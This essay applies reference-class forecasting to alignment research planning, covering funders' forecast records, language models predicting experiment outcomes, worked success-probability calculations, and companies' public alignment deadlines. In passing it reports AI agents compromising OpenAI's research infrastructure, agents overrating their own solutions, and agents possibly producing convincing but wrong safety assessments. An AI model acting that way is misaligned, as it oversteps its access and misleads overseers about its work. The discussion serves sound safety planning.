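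One tram line cannot show whether the method is accurate, because even if a 20% risk estimate is right, about one project in five will go over budget. A proper test would set the budgets of many projects at that risk level and check whether about 80% stayed within them. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, but an endorsement doesn't test its accuracy. McKinsey Quarterly cites research showing that the correct reference class can reduce estimation errors by 70%, although planners can't be sure beforehand which class that is. The most direct evidence is still Lovallo and colleagues' work on investments and films.

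An uplift raises every rail project's budget by the same percentage, so it cannot be used to identify which one will go furthest over budget. Planners who expect a 57% uplift can lower their first estimate to make room for it, and builders who know about the extra money may spend it. Lovallo advises that everyone involved, including the most senior decision maker, should agree on the reference class before anyone sees the resulting forecast.

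Britain requires transport projects to use a reference class, and Lovallo thinks a government requirement is the best arrangement. His colleague Tim Koller, a McKinsey partner, finds that the people responsible for a project struggle to take the outside view themselves. In many large companies, the central finance teams that could do it for them barely have time to add up the numbers that business units send in.

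Samotin and colleagues asked their interviewees about a weaker rule requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement with it. Sixty percent supported it. Some thought it would bring disagreements into the open, and one said that only a requirement would make people invest in the system. Opponents expected analysts to treat it as a formality, or to resent it enough to undermine the forecasts in the long run.

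An analyst can satisfy the weaker rule by writing one sentence and changing nothing else, whereas an uplift changes the budget whether or not the planner believes in it. But it does so even when she has a good reason to expect her project to cost less. A combined rule could make the uplifted figure the default and allow a lower one only with a written reason, which someone could later check against the result.

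## Using outside forecasts to plan alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Planning it requires forecasts about small matters, such as when an experiment will finish, and very large ones, such as whether anyone will know how to align highly capable AI before somebody builds it. Base rates can help only with forecasts for which there are past cases to count.

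| Planning question | Past cases to count |
|---|---|
| How long will this study take? | The lab's earlier studies |
| Will a conference accept the paper? | Earlier submissions |
| Will another group get the same result? | Earlier attempts at replication |
| Will training on this data make a model misbehave? | Earlier training runs |
| Will the company keep the team for the whole project? | Earlier company research teams |
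| Will researchers solve alignment in time? | None |

The last question has no reference class because nobody has built an AI far more capable than people and found out whether it was aligned. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that researchers have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests and models deliberately trained to misbehave, and judge how relevant the results are. A lab could correctly forecast the result of every honesty test and still misjudge what the results mean for a more capable system.

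### Funders' records of their own forecasts

Funders follow many projects to completion, so they can calculate base rates from their own files. At Open Philanthropy, staff who investigate a possible grant often write down forecasts, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 of these forecasts, 743 of which staff had scored as true or false. The mean Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

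The staff were well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as they predicted. The exception was forecasts above 90%, of which just over half came true, but there were only eight of those. The staff were poor at discrimination, which is telling apart events that will happen from events that won't, and scored 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspects their discrimination was poor because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

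The clinical investigators who forecast their own trials had the opposite problem, so a funder could usefully combine its records with researchers' rankings of projects.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar exercise at a charity evaluator. Of 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, 198 had resolved. Staff were slightly too optimistic about events they thought likely and slightly too pessimistic about events they thought unlikely. They found that they and the organisations they fund often expect work to finish sooner than it does. They couldn't score some forecasts on time because GiveWell was late with the analysis needed to settle them.

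Both records have gaps. At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring. The grants also covered subjects such as vaccine trials, hen welfare and clean water, so their success rates are a poor guide to alignment projects. A funder of alignment research would have to build its own list of each grantee's forecast and actual dates.

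### Language models that forecast experiments

A lab that runs thousands of experiments has far more past cases than a funder, and a language model can read all of them. In 2025, models needed special training to make good use of such records. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of research ideas from conference papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing, even when they could search earlier papers. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

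Wen and colleagues also tested human specialists on 45 pairs about language models. A majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. The difference is only seven pairs, and the best specialist on each topic, chosen with hindsight, averaged 60%. But the specialists had relevant experience and spent about nine minutes on each pair, so a senior colleague's quick opinion may be little help to a lab choosing between two ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports similar training with a much smaller model.

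Newer models can forecast experiments without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much each of 269 proposed changes would alter the score on a machine-learning task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in results. All five underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of 1.2.

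Three of the five models had also proposed the changes, and they showed no sign of favouring their own changes. People usually favour their own estimates, so this difference is useful, but Bansal and colleagues did not test whether the models would revise a forecast after seeing someone else's.

In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the earlier results in the same run. Models have closed about half of the gap between the error of a rule that predicts no change and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. In the main part of the study, models and 24 human experts directed experiments on eight research problems while another AI system wrote the code. Opus 5.5 matched the results of the best human attempts with less than half the computing time.

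Records of past experiments improve these forecasts. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experiments in nine research settings. When models chose which experiments to run on a fixed budget, knowledge from past experiments in the same setting raised the best gain they achieved by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings raised it by 11.6%. This partly answers the objection that alignment is too young to have reference classes, because records from neighbouring work provided almost three-quarters of the benefit.

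Some of this work forecasts alignment results directly. Training a model on data with a narrow flaw can make it misbehave much more widely, and developers usually find out only afterwards. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that estimates this risk before training. An AI agent reads the training data and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula combines those ratings with the base rate of that kind of misbehaviour in earlier training runs and the model's current rate of misbehaviour.

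The researchers tested the system on datasets it had not seen and on models more capable than those it had learned from. Given one case in which misbehaviour rose and another in which it did not, the system correctly rated the first as the more likely to rise in 80% of comparisons, against 65% for the best model that they simply asked for a forecast. Misbehaviour rose in about 22% of cases. Always forecasting 22% would have given a Brier score of about 0.17, and the system scored 0.134.

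The system's success suggests that a forecaster can learn from weaker models and apply what it learned to stronger ones, as alignment researchers often have to do. But the system predicted answers to multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used it to remove suspect training data, the resulting models usually chose better answers, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

AI agents can greatly overestimate their own chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. When Gemini 3 Pro reviewed finished solutions written by the same model, it gave them a 77% chance of being correct on average, but only 22% were. The figures for GPT-5.2-Codex were 73% and 35%. Telling the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.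 For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling its estimates to fit the actual results worked far better.

These models are now out of date, and the ones Bansal and colleagues tested may be better calibrated. A lab that hands projects to AI agents should still record how often the agents succeed, as it should for people.

### One project worked through

A researcher gives her new training method a 60% chance of making a language model more honest. Her lab has tried 20 similar methods, and 5 of them worked, so the base rate is 25%. She has no record of her own forecasts from which to calculate the best weight, so she counts both figures equally and averages their log odds:

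- her forecast: ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41
- the base rate: ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10
- the average: −0.35, which converts back to a probability of about 41%.

Her group wants at least an 85% chance that some method works before the next model is ready. If it runs n independent projects that each have a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Forecast | Chance for each project | Independent projects needed | Chance of at least one success |
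|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's own | 60% | 3 | 94% |
| Equal weights | 41% | 4 | 88% |
| Base rate | 25% | 7 | 87% |

The base rate is uncertain, because a lab with a true success rate of 15% or 35% could easily have had 5 successes in 20 attempts. The group would need 12 projects if the rate were 15%, or 5 if it were 35%.

Whether to start a project depends on what success is worth. If a working method is worth five times the project's cost, any chance of success above 20% justifies starting, and all three forecasts exceed that. If it is worth only three times the cost, the chance has to be above 33%, so a researcher who adopted the base rate outright would not start.

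The base rate can also affect whether a researcher should continue a project at a checkpoint. Suppose her pilot study uses a quarter of the budget, and pilots go well for 90% of the methods that eventually work and 30% of those that don't. If her pilot goes badly, the odds of success fall to a seventh of what they were. If success is still worth five times the full cost, spending the remaining three-quarters makes sense only when the chance of success is above 15%.

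| Forecast before the pilot | Chance after a bad pilot | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | Continue |
| 41% | 9% | Stop |
| 25% | 5% | Stop |

A researcher who believes her own 60% forecast would continue the project whatever the pilot showed. If she accepts 41%, she would still start it but would stop after a bad pilot.

A project with a 5% chance of success is worth funding if success is worth more than 20 times the cost, so a low base rate is not enough reason to reject it. But a funder would need 37 independent projects of this kind for an 85% chance of at least one success, so nobody should plan a release date around a single one, even if it is worth funding.

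The calculations so far assume that the projects succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely within one lab. The projects might all depend on the same idea, for instance that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this idea is wrong, in which case every project fails, and that each project's overall chance of success is unchanged. The group would then need 5 projects instead of 4 if each has a 41% chance of success, and 9 instead of 7 if each has a 25% chance.

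If there is a 30% chance that an idea is wrong, no number of projects based on it can give an 85% chance of success. Four such projects, each with a 41% chance, would give only 68%. Two projects based on that idea and two based on a separate one with the same risk would give 83%. When projects share an assumption, adding another that depends on it helps much less than adding one that doesn't.

### Public targets for alignment

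Some companies have set public dates for alignment research and for the AI systems that might do it.

| Target | Set | Due | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | July 2027 | Company disbanded the team in 2024 |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Reached |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due |
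| Anthropic: interpretability that reliably detects most problems in models | April 2025 | 2027 | Now part of alignment assessments |
| Anthropic: more complete checks that training follows its principles for Claude | By May 2026 | October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Anthropic: automated attacks on its safeguards that beat outside testers | By May 2026 | January 2027 | Met early |

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. The company promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success was not guaranteed, but was optimistic because early experiments were promising, measures of progress had improved, and researchers could already study the problem on existing models. This was an inside view, since these reasons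 all came from the work itself.

OpenAI's Superalignment plan failed for reasons outside the research. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the computing power it was promised. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the Superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe*, citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team a year after announcing it. Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, was leaving the company, and the other, Jan Leike, complained that safety had come second to products.

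A forecaster looking only at the research plan would have missed these risks. A record of how many company research teams with multi-year budgets got the money and lasted the full term would have been more useful, though nobody appears to have compiled one. OpenAI continued its alignment work after the team ended, but its *Research acceleration* (2026), published ten months before the original deadline, states that the company does not yet know how to get safely to aligned AI that fully improves itself.

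OpenAI did better with its date for an automated research intern. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* traces the target to October 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman also set the date for an automated researcher. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It met the target on schedule, in September 2026. The target was for what AI can do, though, and people still choose the company's research priorities.

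In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's 2027 goal for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. He also gave a personal forecast, saying he would bet strongly that interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The goal and the forecast are not for identical outcomes, but the goal is at least three years earlier. An outsider who treats a company's goal as its best estimate may therefore expect results much sooner than its leaders do.

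Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company updates, gives some idea of progress. By October 2026, interpretability had become an important part of how Anthropic assesses its models' alignment, and all its recent reports on new models included interpretability evidence. The roadmap does not say that these methods detect most problems, and none of its current goals sets a date by which they should. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post by a researcher who used to be more hopeful, argues against expecting interpretability to provide highly reliable safeguards.

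The roadmap's other goals show how much a clear test matters. Anthropic's goal for automated attacks was to outdo the outside testers it pays to find weaknesses. Its system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two where people had taken weeks or months. The company met the goal at least two months early.

The alignment goal in the May version of Anthropic's roadmap had no such end point. The company promised to make its checks on training more systematic and to test its assessment methods on deliberately misaligned models. In October it reported that it had done this testing less extensively than intended. It had also dropped a routine check of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic then retired the goal and is reconsidering which alignment goals would be most effective.

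Anthropic's roadmap has too few goals to establish a success rate, and the company sets dates partly to make its departments work together, so they are not pure forecasts. But the roadmap could become a useful reference class as it grows, because the company keeps old versions and records changes. The deadline for one security project moved from May to September 2026 before Anthropic judged that the project had broadly succeeded. Without the earlier version, an outsider might have counted the project as on time.

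### Late projects and early AI

Amodei also wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his dates, such systems could exist at least three years before interpretability can reliably diagnose their problems. Correcting for the usual forecasting errors would tend to lengthen that gap.

Researchers often underestimate how long their own work will take, and outsiders have often predicted that AI capabilities would arrive later than they did. An alignment project's margin is the time between when it finishes and when the capability arrives, so both errors make this margin look longer than it is. If a researcher expects to finish a safety method in 12 months, and outsiders expect the AI system that needs it in 24, she has a year to spare on these forecasts.

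Now suppose the AI system arrives in 15 months and her project takes 1.6 times as long as she expects, about the same overrun as the honours theses in Buehler and colleagues' study.

| Forecasts corrected | Project finishes | AI system arrives | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| The project only | Month 19 | Month 24 | 5 months |
| The AI system only | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
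| Both | Month 19 | Month 15 | −4 months |

Correcting either error alone still leaves her some time, but correcting both means the method arrives four months too late. A planner who trusts researchers about their projects and outsiders about AI is therefore using the more optimistic forecast for each.

AI experts have also made the second error, though usually to a lesser degree than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out under the post that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Even so, it reached that score about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

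The size of this error changes, as the more accurate benchmark forecasts for 2025 showed, so researchers shouldn't subtract a fixed number of months from every forecast. A researcher can more easily correct for her own overruns, because she can look up her past projects.

The dates companies set for themselves can also leave little room for delay. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, but its broad security upgrade is due in July 2027. If that automation arrives in early 2027 and the upgrade is even slightly late, the company will lack some of that protection for more than half a year.

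Since no base rate exists for whether alignment will be ready in time, Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several possible futures and deciding in advance which events should force a change of plan. Their examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. A lab could choose such events for its alignment projects and agree beforehand whether to delay an AI system's release, restrict its use or switch to a simpler safety method if the system is ready before the method meant to make it safe.

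### When AI does more of the research

A researcher might object that past projects no longer predict how long hers will take, since AI agents now do much of the work. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. eWeek explains that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Her objection may be only partly right. Suppose past projects took 12 months, with 4 for writing code, 5 for waiting for computers and running experiments, and 3 for analysis and writing. If agents cut the coding time by three-quarters, the project takes 9 months, only a quarter less than before. A lab that recorded only total times would have to guess at this adjustment, so labs should record how long each step takes.

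OpenAI's experience suggests that other steps can also get slower. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. The computing power used for one major kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted. A delay like this affects many projects at once, even if their agents write code quickly.

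Faster research may also help alignment less than it helps AI capabilities, because alignment researchers often lack a clear score for their experiments, while people improving a benchmark result always have one. In most of Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the models could tell from a clear score whether an experiment had worked. When the researchers hid the scoring method, one model lost its advantage over the human experts and its efficiency fell by about half, though they did this on only four problems and the drop was not statistically significant.

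*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but wrong assessment of a system's safety even without trying to sabotage the work. Alignment has fewer ways than most fields to expose such mistakes. If agents produce ten times as many results, checking them may take longer than before. A lab that shortens its base rates for project length because agents now write the code should keep the time for checking unchanged until its own records show that checking has become faster too.
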